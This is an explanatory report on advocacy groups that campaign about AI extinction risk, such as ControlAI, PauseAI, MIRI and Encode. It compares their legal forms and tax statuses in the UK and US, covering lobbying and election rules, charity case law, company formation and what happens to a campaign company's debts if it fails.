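# Non-profit advocacy groups on AI extinction risk: legal structures, lobbying and campaigning in the UK and the US

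## What these groups are and which legal terms apply to them

Non-profit advocacy groups on AI extinction risk try to persuade governments and the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans, and that the law should prevent it. The oldest dates from 2000, but most appeared after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to the subject beyond specialist forums. They now include a research institute, a volunteer protest movement, several lobbying organisations in Washington and at least one body that puts money into election campaigns.

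An advocacy group's legal form and tax status, which its founders choose early on, affect a good deal of what it may do. The terms "charity", "non-profit" and "lobbying" have narrower meanings in law than in everyday use, and their legal meanings differ between the UK and the US.

### What the groups claim and what they ask for

The usual argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI, a campaign group that works in London and Washington, argues that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method for containing or controlling it. According to the page, developing it anywhere could therefore cause human extinction, so governments must stop everyone from building it. The group wants a worldwide prohibition because a ban in one country would protect nobody if a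 laboratory in another country went ahead. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, while the more common definition is based on ability. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a statute, since a regulator can at least try to test a system's abilities before release but can hardly measure its power against that of a nation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and outreach body in Berkeley, California, makes a stronger claim than ControlAI, which speaks of what could happen. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome because it expects the leading companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue the goals people want. In a blog post from May, MIRI (2026) put this slightly more mildly, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome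 if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

These groups differ more in what they demand than in what they claim. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, and its staff have drafted a text for governments to sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence alone and declines to back policies that do not deal with extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. It supports the continued development of narrower AI, according to *ControlAI*, a profile on the recruitment site Built In. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general systems. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, the founder of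 its American namesake, PauseAI US, describes that group's aim as a treaty that would pause frontier development until representative oversight is in place. Humans in Control, an American grassroots organisation, favours barring any company or country from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

Other groups ask for safety rules that let developers keep building. Encode, a small American advocacy team, lists three such state laws among its successes. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to be transparent about their safety measures and protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires transparency and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring third-party audits of companies' safety practices. As Encode describes them, these laws regulate how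 companies build their models but not whether they may build a superintelligence.

### Groups that name extinction and groups that do not

ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI lead their public messaging with the risk of extinction. PauseAI US trains volunteers to speak "plainly and directly" to their representatives about human extinction. Four other organisations have overlapping concerns but describe them differently.

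Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants rules that protect the public while fostering innovation, and its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists current harms, national security and "emerging risks" as its subjects. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, presents itself as a defender of American leadership in AI against national security threats and lists chip manufacturing first among its priorities. Encode warns of bioweapons, harm to children and lost liberties. It also warns of AI that could "entirely escape human control", which is part of the extinction argument, but does not go on to say that extinction could follow. Public First Action speaks of safeguards. At its launch, co-founder Brad Carson, a former congressman, talked of guarding against risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity", according to the press release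 quoted in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

This split in public language is a poor guide to what the people involved believe. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety itself organised the best-known public statement on extinction from AI, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed. Its Action Fund addresses lawmakers, and a congressional office is presumably more willing to take a meeting about chip security than one about human extinction. Some people also have roles in more than one organisation. Carson, for example, is president of ARI and a co-founder of Public First Action.

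The line between groups that campaign on extinction risk and those that campaign on other AI harms is not stable. On 12 November 2026, four online safety and consumer advocacy organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint, which refers to products that "could kill us all". The headline of the plaintiffs' own announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks instead.

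Groups that do name extinction have some trouble staying focused on it. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post seeking funding for PauseAI, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, though this is one volunteer's impression. The Australian group therefore tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. Another commenter passed on the harsher objection that a movement built on public anger at AI may lose control of that anger to more skilled political operators, such as companies that write themselves an exemption into a treaty and use it to shut out rivals. PauseAI replied that a precise demand and a trained membership make such a takeover harder. That is reasonable, but neither side offered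 a way to test its prediction.

### Legal form, tax status and charity

A legal form lets a group employ staff, sign a lease and be sued in its own name. A tax status determines how the state treats the organisation's income and its donors' gifts for tax purposes, and usually comes with conditions on what the organisation does. GovAI, which researches AI policy and does not campaign, is a section 501(c)(3) organisation in the US, according to its website. This is a tax status. Its UK subsidiary is a company limited by guarantee, which is a legal form. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small fixed sum towards its debts if it winds up.

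Two American tax statuses matter most here, and both take their names from paragraphs of the federal tax code.

- **501(c)(3)** is the status for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income; in return the law limits lobbying and bans election campaigning.
- **501(c)(4)** is the status for social welfare organisations. Donors get no deduction, but the organisation may lobby without limit and do some election campaigning.

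Neither is a legal form. An American group normally incorporates under state law and gets its federal tax status separately. PauseAI US is a California nonprofit corporation, according to an earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information*, and it is also a 501(c)(3). Legal form and tax status are also separate in the Netherlands. *The stichting*, a guide from the Dutch business register (KVK), explains that a foundation (*stichting*) can ask the tax administration for ANBI status, which gives tax benefits to bodies that serve the public interest. The foundation behind the PauseAI movement has been a *stichting* with ANBI status since 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

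Groups blur the distinction between legal form and tax status when they describe themselves. ControlAI's *About Us* gives a legal form for the UK (a private company limited by guarantee) and a tax status for the US (501(c)(4)), as if the two were equivalent. The descriptions differ because UK tax law has no counterpart to 501(c)(4), so a British campaign group that is not a charity has little to report beyond its legal form.

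"Non-profit", the loosest of these terms, means that an organisation spends any surplus on its purposes instead of paying it out to owners. A charity has to meet a stricter test. In England and Wales, it must have only charitable purposes and benefit the public, and a company limited by guarantee may or may not qualify. ControlAI calls its UK company a non-profit and does not call it a charity. In American usage, "charity" generally means a 501(c)(3), so a 501(c)(4) is a non-profit but not a charity. A 2026 lobbying filing in the U.S. Senate database describes ARI as a "Nonprofit advocacy organization". This is accurate, but it would be equally accurate for a 501(c)(3), so a prospective donor cannot tell from it whether donations are deductible.

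The table below covers twelve organisations. Other sources supply details missing from the groups' own pages. ARI's tax status comes from Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, an entry in a database of non-profits, and Encode's comes from Congress.wiki, which draws on lobbying filings. The entry for the Future of Life Institute, a funder and campaigner that also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, follows InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Public First Action's status comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its launch date comes from Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, which summarises a report in The Hill. Most American groups state only their tax status, so the third column lists only that for them.

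| Organisation | Country | Legal form or tax status | Founded | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | UK, US | Company limited by guarantee (UK); 501(c)(4) (US) | 2023 | Briefing lawmakers; public campaigns |
| PauseAI (global body) | Netherlands | Foundation with ANBI status | 2024; movement 2023 | Organising volunteers and protests |
| PauseAI UK | UK | Limited company | 2023 | British arm of the movement |
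| PauseAI US | US | California nonprofit corporation; 501(c)(3) | 2024 | Training volunteers to lobby |
| MIRI | US | 501(c)(3) | 2000 | Research and public outreach |
| Future of Life Institute (InfluenceWatch) | US | 501(c)(3) | 2014 | Advocacy and sponsored research |
| Humans in Control | US | Paired 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) | 2026 | Grassroots organising before the 2028 election |
| Alliance for Secure AI | US | 501(c)(3) | 2025 | Public education and advertising |
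| Americans for Responsible Innovation | US | 501(c)(4) | 2023 | Federal policy advocacy |
| Encode | US | 501(c)(4) | 2020 | Promoting state and federal AI laws |
| CAIS Action Fund | US | 501(c)(4) | Not stated on its site | Convening and educating policymakers |
| Public First Action (Axios) | US | 501(c)(4) | 2025 | Advocacy and support for candidates |

PauseAI takes up three rows because several legal persons share the name. PauseAI US is a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, according to the post asking for funds for PauseAI. One reader replied that the public would still credit and blame each for what the other does, despite their legal separation. Both points can be right, because separate incorporation keeps debts and tax conditions apart but does much less to separate reputations.

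### Education, lobbying, election campaigning and protest

The law classifies a group's work by type of activity, and a single campaign can include several types within a month. For example, a group might publish a report arguing that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask a legislator to back a bill against building it. Shortly before an election, it might tell voters which candidate supports the bill.

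The report generally counts as education so long as its argument is based on evidence, even if it reaches a firm conclusion. In either country, a charity or any other organisation in the table may publish it.

Asking the legislator to back the bill is direct lobbying, which means putting a view on specific legislation to legislators or to officials who take part in making it. The report would have become grassroots lobbying if it had ended with even one sentence asking readers to write to their representatives in favour of the bill. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press legislators on specific legislation. US law limits both kinds of lobbying by a 501(c)(3) but not by a 501(c)(4). In England and Wales, a charity may lobby only in support of its charitable purposes, but this restriction does not apply to a non-charitable company.

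The groups' own labels do not always match these definitions. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, all as grassroots lobbying. The calls and emails fit the term if the group prompted the public to make them about a particular bill. A meeting at which a trained volunteer speaks for the organisation about that bill looks more like direct lobbying, and a meeting that only explains the danger, without discussing legislation, may not be lobbying for tax purposes. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. How many of those briefings counted as lobbying depends on what its staff asked for.

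Whether a group may send the message to voters depends on its legal form. A 501(c)(3) may not send it if it favours one candidate, even if it never uses the words "vote for". The group might be allowed to publish a neutral guide to every candidate's position on a range of issues, but very probably not a notice that singles out the supporter of its own bill. A 501(c)(4) may send the message, provided that election work does not become its main activity. If the message openly supports the candidate and the group pays for it without coordinating with any campaign, the payment is called an independent expenditure in US law. In the UK, a group that sends the message may be a non-party campaigner, the term for a person or body that campaigns around elections without standing candidates, and election spending rules can then apply to it. A British charity may not endorse the candidate.

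Humans in Control funds its work through both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(3) pays for public education, volunteer training and community presentations, and the 501(c)(4) pays for the work with candidates that the charity cannot legally fund. Public First Action is more involved in elections. It called on candidates to state their views on AI ahead of the 2026 midterms, as Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported, and it has ties to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates but must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) generally does not have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects to combining a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC, because money that passes through the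 non-profit first can pay for election advertising without the original donor being named. The objection does not apply to a 501(c)(4) that only holds events or commissions polls, as Transformer acknowledges.

Protest does not fit on this scale. If the same group stands outside an AI company's office with placards about extinction, it is neither lobbying a legislature nor backing a candidate, though a placard that names a bill or a politician could change that. The Dutch PauseAI foundation has a charity's tax status and includes organising protests in its 2026 policy plan, so protest and charitable tax status can coexist, at least in Dutch law. Criminal and public-order law sets the main limits on protest, and it applies equally to charities and campaign companies.

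Asking a court to apply existing law is not lobbying. The Alliance for Secure AI, a 501(c)(3), is one of the four plaintiffs in the San Francisco case. It is asking the judge to order a halt to new models, which is more drastic than anything in the three state laws that Encode supported, but the case does not count against the charity's lobbying limit.

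## Choosing and setting up a legal form in the UK

A British group that wants Parliament to prohibit superintelligence has four common legal forms to choose from: a registered charity, a company limited by guarantee that is not a charity, a community interest company (CIC) and an unincorporated association. Charity law and CIC law both exclude bodies whose purpose is to change the law, and the people who run an unincorporated association can be personally liable for its debts. A group that has staff and wants a new law is therefore mostly left with a non-charitable company limited by guarantee.

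### The four forms compared

The table assumes a charity that is itself a company limited by guarantee.

| Form | Who answers for its debts | Tax | Political freedom | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered charity | The company; members owe only their guarantee | No corporation tax on most income spent on its purposes | May seek changes in the law only to support a charitable purpose | Charity register and Companies House |
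| Non-charitable guarantee company | The company; members owe only their guarantee | Corporation tax on profits | Any lawful purpose, including changing the law | Companies House |
| CIC | The company; members owe only their guarantee | Corporation tax on profits | May seek changes in the law only as an incidental activity | Companies House, including a yearly community interest report |
| Unincorporated association | The people who made the contracts | Corporation tax on profits | Any lawful purpose | None as a rule |

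People form an unincorporated association by agreeing on a common purpose and some rules for pursuing it, and they don't have to register it. Amnesty International started this way in 1961, according to *Case Comment* (1983). An association is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease or employ anyone, and whoever signs on its behalf may be personally liable. These limits are tolerable for a local chapter with a few hundred pounds in the bank, but much less so for an organisation with a payroll.

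A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company with a statutory "asset lock", which stops it from handing its assets to private owners, and it must satisfy a regulator that it benefits the community. The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005 bar political campaigning organisations from using this form, a category that includes any body that promotes or opposes changes in the law or public policy, unless that work is incidental to its other activities. A CIC could therefore run courses on AI safety and occasionally answer a government consultation, but it could not exist to get a bill passed. It also pays tax like any other company, so its founders would accept political limits much like a charity's without getting the tax reliefs.

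Gift Aid, one of those reliefs, adds 25% to a UK donor's gift, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Donate*. Direct gifts to PauseAI's Dutch foundation do not qualify, according to PauseAI's *Tax deductible donations*. A non-charitable company, however, can easily put its salaried chief executive on its board, whereas a charity needs specific authority to pay a trustee.

Company law is largely the same across the UK, but charity law varies. In Northern Ireland, as in England and Wales, nobody can set up a charity for a political purpose, according to the Charity Commission for Northern Ireland's *Guidance on Charities and Politics*. Scotland's 2005 charity statute expressly excludes political parties, and bodies that exist to advance one, from charitable status, but does not mention law reform. The charity rules described below are those of England and Wales.

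### Why a body set up to change the law cannot be a charity

The rule that a trust for political purposes cannot be charitable began as an aside by Lord Parker in *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917). Relatives of Charles Bowman had contested his bequest to the Secular Society Ltd, which promoted a morality without religion, and the House of Lords let the society keep the money. Lord Parker said that disestablishing the Church or reforming the marriage laws were political objects. Anyone could lawfully work for them, but a trust for them could not be charitable, because a court "has no means of judging" whether a proposed change in the law would benefit the public. The society was a company limited by guarantee, and it could take the bequest because a company does not have to be a charity to own property, a point that campaign companies still rely on.

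Earlier judges had been more lenient, and in 1895 one of them accepted anti-vivisection societies as charities. The House of Lords overruled that decision in *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1947), where the society claimed the income tax exemption given to charities. A majority refused the exemption on two grounds. The society's main object was political, because it wanted Parliament to abolish experiments on live animals. The society had also failed to show a public benefit, because on the evidence the loss to medical research would outweigh any moral gain from abolition. The second ground is hard to reconcile with the first, because the judges assessed the effects of a change in the law, which Lord Parker had thought courts unable to do.

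Amnesty International tested the rule more carefully by putting the parts of its work that it believed to be charitable into a separate trust. The trust's purposes included freeing prisoners of conscience, abolishing torture and researching human rights. In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, reported in 1982, Mr Justice Slade refused to declare the trust a charity. He held that relieving human suffering could be a charitable purpose, but not where one of the main objects was political. His definition of a political purpose, which *Advocating Reform and Political Charities* treats as the leading one, includes supporting a party and seeking to change the law or government policy, in the UK or abroad. A group that wants a worldwide ban therefore could not gain charitable status for a trust by having it campaign only for a treaty or for US legislation.

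Slade later explained, as an appeal judge in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986), that the research trusts would have been charitable on their own but were mere adjuncts to the political purposes set out earlier in the deed. One political purpose is therefore enough to disqualify a whole organisation from charitable status.

Two reasons support the rule. The first is that judges lack the evidence to say whether a new law would do good. The second is that a judge who declared a proposed law beneficial would intrude on Parliament's constitutional role. The first reason is weaker, as the vivisection case shows, and judges elsewhere have rejected the rule altogether. In 2010, in a case about the aid campaign group Aid/Watch, the High Court of Australia held that generating public debate about government policy can itself benefit the public, whichever side is right. English courts have not followed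 that decision. The constitutional argument remains respectable, although a court could recognise that a debate is worth having without endorsing any proposed law.

### What CC9 allows a charity to do

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (CC9), last updated on 7 November 2022, turns this case law into practical rules. These allow more than many trustees think, and the Commission rewrote the guidance partly because it had found charities censoring themselves.

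Charity Commission guidance separates "campaigning" from "political activity". Campaigning means raising awareness, changing public attitudes or pressing for existing laws to be observed. Political activity means trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body. A charity that urged an AI developer to stop training more powerful models would not be engaging in political activity, because the developer is a private company, but urging a minister to order the developer to stop would count. The Commission also treats the United Nations and foreign governments as public bodies, so lobbying for a treaty is political activity.

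A charity can brief MPs, support or oppose a bill, propose a new one and ask its supporters to help, provided the trustees reasonably expect this to further its charitable purposes. Political activity may not become the charity's "continuing and sole activity", or the reason it exists. The guidance, CC9, sets no percentage limit, and a charity may spend all its resources on political activity for a time. CC9 gives the example of a village preservation society that devotes all its resources to fighting one large development, while reviewing the decision regularly. An AI charity that had spent years on research and teaching could presumably do the same while Parliament debated a superintelligence bill. A new charity that had only ever engaged in political activity would find this harder to justify.

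Charities can publish emotive or controversial material if it is lawful, factually accurate and has a legitimate evidence base. A charity could therefore put the possibility of human extinction on a poster, but it would want to be able to show the source of any probability or date. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, a shorter guide published on 12 October 2022, advises trustees to keep written records of how they reached decisions about such material and to weigh the effect on the charity's reputation.

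A charity can never take part in party politics. It can publish how individual MPs voted on an issue to try to change their minds, and it can comment on one party's draft manifesto if it offers to do the same for the other main parties. Its chief executive cannot, in that role, sign a newspaper letter backing a candidate. Separate rules apply when an election approaches.

### Could preventing extinction be a charitable purpose?

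The case for charitable status starts with the Charities Act 2011, which replaced the 2006 Act that CC9 still cites. The 2011 Act lists thirteen descriptions of charitable purposes, including "the advancement of health or the saving of lives". The survival of the human race clearly benefits the public, and pursuing it does not inherently depend on legislation. A group could research how to control AI systems, train engineers, educate the public and put direct pressure on companies, none of which is political activity under CC9. It could then lobby for new laws as one method among several. The Charity Commission says it would accept an environmental body on these terms even if some of its work aimed to change the government's policy on airports.

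The boundary between charitable and political purposes has also moved before. The Commission once regarded the promotion of human rights as political but now accepts it as a charitable purpose. In 2014 the First-tier Tribunal went further and recognised the Human Dignity Trust, which supports court challenges to laws against homosexuality, as a charity. It reasoned that upholding rights already in a constitution is not the same as changing the law. An AI group might try a similar argument based on the state's existing duty to protect life, but it would still need to find a law that its opponents were breaking.

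However, CC9 gives the example of an organisation set up to protect life by preventing all abortions. The Commission rejects its application for registration, despite the words "protect life", because only a change in the law could achieve its purpose. ControlAI's case for a worldwide ban closely resembles this example, since ControlAI argues that prohibition is the only protection. The more firmly a group holds that only prohibition will work, the weaker its claim to be a charity. A group that thinks technical research might succeed has a stronger claim, even if it is just as worried.

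Under the vivisection case, a regulator asked to approve a campaign against superintelligence would also have to weigh the large benefits that supporters of advanced AI expect in medicine and science against a risk whose size experts dispute. The death of everyone would outweigh any medical benefit, but whether the danger is real and whether a ban would avert it are both in dispute. In *Southwood v Attorney General* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a project that offered public education about militarism and disarmament. Peace was an acceptable aim, but the project was based on the assumption that disarmament was the way to secure it, and the court could not say whether that was true. Casemine, a database of judgments, lists the case with *McGovern* as authority for the same principle. Almost the same reasoning applies to a campaign based on the assumption that prohibiting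 superintelligence is the way to secure human survival.

Education is the safer route. Safe AI London Ltd is a registered charity, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives its objects as advancing education in AI safety by supporting interdisciplinary research, publishing useful results and contributing "in a broad and diverse way" to public debate. The objects do not mention extinction or legislation. The phrase "broad and diverse" looks like a legal precaution, since education in charity law must let people reach their own conclusions. In the Koeppler case, the court accepted conferences on political subjects as charitable partly because participants exchanged views and came both to learn and to instruct.

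This route is somewhat harder to use for advocacy about a technology that does not yet exist. *Charitable Causes, Political Causes and Involvement* (1980), a printed lecture, distinguished propaganda, which usually advocates change, from education, which largely spreads knowledge about what exists. A forecast of human extinction is not knowledge of what exists, although the evidence behind it may be. Teaching that evidence together with the objections to it should qualify as education, but a course designed to recruit supporters for a ban probably would not.

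No English court appears to have ruled on whether preventing extinction from AI is a charitable object. On the existing authorities, an applicant whose object is "to save lives by advancing research into catastrophic risks from AI and public understanding of them" has a fair chance of registration, while one whose object is "to save humanity by securing a ban on superintelligence" has almost none. Careful drafting does not guarantee registration, because the Charity Commission can look at an applicant's activities when it doubts the stated purpose.

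Founders who want to do both kinds of work can set up two bodies. CC9 expressly allows a charity to work alongside an associated non-charitable campaigning organisation, and Amnesty's British section pairs a campaigning company with a charitable trust. The charity may pay the company only for work that furthers the charity's own purposes, so the two need separate accounts and, ideally, some different board members. The Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, says in its *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance* that a charity campaigning with non-charities must make sure their links to parties or candidates do not compromise its independence.

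### Forming a company limited by guarantee

The Charity Commission names the company limited by guarantee as an alternative to charity status for an organisation whose main aim is to get a new law passed. One person can form such a company under the Companies Act 2006.

The founders apply to Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies. They send the articles of association (the company's rulebook), a statement of guarantee, and a memorandum in which the first members declare that they wish to form the company. In the application, they give the company's name, registered office and email address, name its first directors and anyone who will have significant control over it, and confirm that its purposes are lawful. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity. The company becomes a legal person when Companies House issues a certificate of incorporation.

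Each member's guarantee is often only £1 and lasts for a year after they leave. Members can remove a director by a simple majority of votes and rewrite the articles by a three-quarters majority. Many small organisations make the directors the only members, which is convenient but leaves nobody to hold the board to account. Opening membership to every supporter, with one vote each, makes the board accountable, but members could in time change what the company campaigns for if many recruits, as in PauseAI Australia, care more about other AI grievances than about extinction.

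Under the 2006 Act, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, so a non-charitable company does not need an objects clause. A campaign group usually wants one anyway, because donors like to see what their money is for and directors need a standard for judging their decisions. A suitable clause might read "to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, including by promoting changes in law and policy in any country", though a charity could not include the part about changing law and policy.

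### Why the articles, and not the form, make the company non-profit

In law, a company limited by guarantee is not necessarily a non-profit, although people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Such a company pays no dividends in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the form itself prevents it from distributing profits to its members. Section 37 of the Companies Act reflects this possibility by making void any provision that gives a share of a guarantee company's profits to someone other than a member.

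If founders submit no articles of their own, the government's model articles for guarantee companies apply automatically. These limit each member's liability to £1 and set out how directors meet and vote, but they contain no objects clause and no ban on distributing profits. If the company is wound up voluntarily, the Insolvency Act 1986 gives the members whatever remains after its debts are paid, unless the articles provide otherwise. Company law could therefore allow a group to raise £1 million from the public, close with £400,000 unspent and divide that money between two founders. Donors who gave for a stated purpose might have other claims, but they would have to go to court to establish them.

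Two clauses prevent the company from distributing its profits or assets to its members. The first requires the company to apply all its income to its objects and forbids any payment to members as members, while allowing reasonable salaries, expenses and rent. The second requires any surplus left when the company is wound up to go to another body with similar objects, or to a charity.

Even then, members with three-quarters of the votes can delete both clauses. The founders can entrench the clauses by requiring a larger majority or an outside person's consent, but the members can usually still remove them if they all agree. By contrast, a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent for changes of this sort, and a CIC's members cannot vote to remove its asset lock. A donor to a non-charitable company therefore has to read the articles, and would be wise to check who the members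 are.

A guarantee company can leave the word "Limited" out of its name if its articles contain both restrictions and its objects promote commerce, art, science, education, religion, charity or a profession. Securing a ban on a technology does not clearly fit any of these categories, so a campaign company may have to keep the word even if its articles contain both restrictions.

### Directors, control, filings and tax

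A private company needs at least one human director. The Act sets out seven general duties for directors: to act within the company's powers, promote its success, exercise independent judgment, use reasonable care, skill and diligence, avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from third parties and declare any interest in a proposed transaction. "Success" normally means the benefit of the members, but where a company has other purposes, it means achieving those purposes. If a group's articles make reducing extinction risk its purpose, its directors must therefore act in the way they honestly consider most likely to reduce that risk. A director who owned shares in an AI developer, or whose consultancy hoped for a contract from the group, would have a conflict of interest to deal with.

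The company must also tell Companies House about its "people with significant control". In a guarantee company these are mainly people who hold more than 25% of the votes, can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or otherwise exercise significant influence. If a company has three members with equal votes, all three go on the public register, but with four members none qualifies on votes alone, because each holds exactly 25%. Funding the company, even entirely, does not put a donor on the register unless the money brings actual influence over how the company runs.

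A private company files a confirmation statement and annual accounts every year. The confirmation statement verifies that the company's details on the register are up to date, and is normally due within fourteen days of the end of the review period. The accounts report the company's finances and are normally due within nine months of the end of its financial year. Companies House's *Company Overview for BUILDING SECURE FUTURE LTD* lists both deadlines for a London company limited by guarantee that works in educational services. Its accounts to 31 July 2026 are due on 30 April 2027. Its confirmation statement for 15 July 2026 was due on 29 July, and the page shows a public warning that it is overdue.

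A private company that files its accounts late pays a penalty of between £150 and £1,500, or more if it is late two years running. If it keeps failing to respond, Companies House can take the more serious step of striking it off the register, and its remaining property then passes to the Crown.

A non-charitable company discloses less in its accounts than a charity does. A small company can usually file without a profit and loss account or an audit, and no company has to name its donors in its accounts. Members who make up at least a tenth of the total can demand an audit, but a donor who is not a member has no such right.

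Corporation tax applies to non-profits as well as businesses, although the bill is often small. Genuine donations are not normally taxable income, because the donor is not buying anything. Bank interest, trading profits and capital gains are taxable. Since April 2023 the rate has been 19% on profits up to £50,000 and 25% above £250,000, with a sliding scale between them. If a group received £900,000 in gifts, spent it all on campaigning and earned £20,000 in bank interest, it would owe about £3,800, because campaigning costs are not generally deductible from interest. A charity that spent the same interest on its charitable purposes would owe nothing. The company must tell HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, within three months of becoming active. It pays any tax within nine months and a day of the end of its accounting period and files its return within twelve months.

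### ControlAI's company

"ControlAI" is a trading name of Secure Future Research Ltd, according to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*, so its filings appear on the companies register under the company's name. As the data controller, the company is also responsible for the data it collects on supporters' political opinions, which UK data protection law treats as especially sensitive whatever the collector's legal form.

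ControlAI's choice of a non-charitable company fits its work. It invites MPs to introduce its bill in Parliament and gives the public a tool for asking their MPs to back legislation prohibiting superintelligence. Under the Charity Commission's guidance CC9, seeking such legislation is a political purpose, and an organisation with that central aim would be refused registration as a charity.

ControlAI cites only the company's legal form when it calls the company a nonprofit, but only the articles could establish that status. Web searches under either name do not turn up the company's Companies House record, articles or latest accounts. This does not suggest a problem, since Companies House keeps a public file on every registered company and search engines cover those files patchily. However, the only evidence here for ControlAI's non-profit status in the UK is its own statement, and it remains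 unconfirmed who the company's members are and what would happen to its assets if it closed.

ControlAI's accounts may not disclose much in any case, because the group could well be small enough to qualify for the lighter reporting rules for small companies. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a community that collaborates with the group, reports that it had between 9 and 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026.

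The German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) has an entry for ControlAI's American body, identified in a related document, Lobbyregister's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), as Control AI US Inc. Between February and December 2025, the American body received between €110,001 and €120,000 from "Secure Future Research" as an unrestricted donation for its general work. The entry does not give the donor's country, but the name matches the British company's. A ban on distributing profits would not ordinarily prevent such a gift, because a company can pay another organisation to advance the same objects. Donors to the British company might therefore want to read its objects clause closely, since their money may pay for work in another country.

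### What happens if the company fails with £50,000 of debts

Suppose a campaign company has three directors and five members, each of whom has guaranteed £1. Its main donor withdraws. The company owes £2,000 in wages and holiday pay, £6,000 in tax deducted from its employees' pay, and £42,000 to its landlord, a printer and a polling firm. It has £15,000 in the bank, and nobody holds security over its property.

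A liquidator takes control, collects the assets and pays the debts in the order set by the Insolvency Act. If the liquidation costs £5,000, then £10,000 remains, to which the members add £5 between them. The wages are paid first, assuming they fall within the statutory limits, and then the tax. That leaves £2,005 for the other creditors, who receive just under 5p for every pound they are owed and lose the remaining £39,995. The members get nothing back but owe nothing more, and the clause sending surplus assets to a similar body has no effect because there is no surplus. Money that a donor gave on trust for a particular project may fall outside this process, which is one reason to keep such gifts in a separate account.

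The directors also do not have to pay the company's debts, provided they behaved properly. The most common exception is a contract they signed themselves. Landlords often ask the directors of a new company for a personal guarantee, which still binds them after the company fails. The other exceptions depend on their conduct. Once insolvency is probable, directors must take the creditors' interests into account. A court can order them to contribute to the company's assets for wrongful trading if they knew, or should have known, that it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation, and did not then take every step they should have to limit creditors' losses. Directors would be at obvious risk if they learned in March that the donor had gone, then commissioned a £20,000 poll in May, hoping that another donor would turn up. A court can also disqualify unfit directors from running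 any company for two to fifteen years.

If the same people had campaigned as an unincorporated association, the landlord, the printer and the polling firm could have pursued whoever authorised the contracts for the full £42,000, including from their personal savings and homes.

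## Choosing and setting up a legal form in the US

An American campaign group deals with two levels of government. A state creates the corporation, which limits liability much as a British company limited by guarantee does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, then applies the tax code to it. Incorporating as a nonprofit in Delaware or California does not exempt a group from federal tax, and a corporation that loses its federal exemption still exists and is still liable for its debts.

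Founders may incorporate in any state and register to operate in others. The state they choose affects filing fees, board rules and state taxes. How much the group may lobby and whether it may back a candidate depend mainly on its federal tax status.

### Three federal tax statuses

Besides charities and social welfare organisations, the tax code exempts political organisations under section 527. These exist mainly to influence who holds public office and include parties, candidates' committees and super PACs.

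| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Section 527 political organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts deductible | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
| Election activity | None for or against a candidate | Some, up to a disputed limit | Must be the main activity |
| Donor disclosure | Large donors named to the IRS but not to the public | No general duty to name donors | Donors named publicly |

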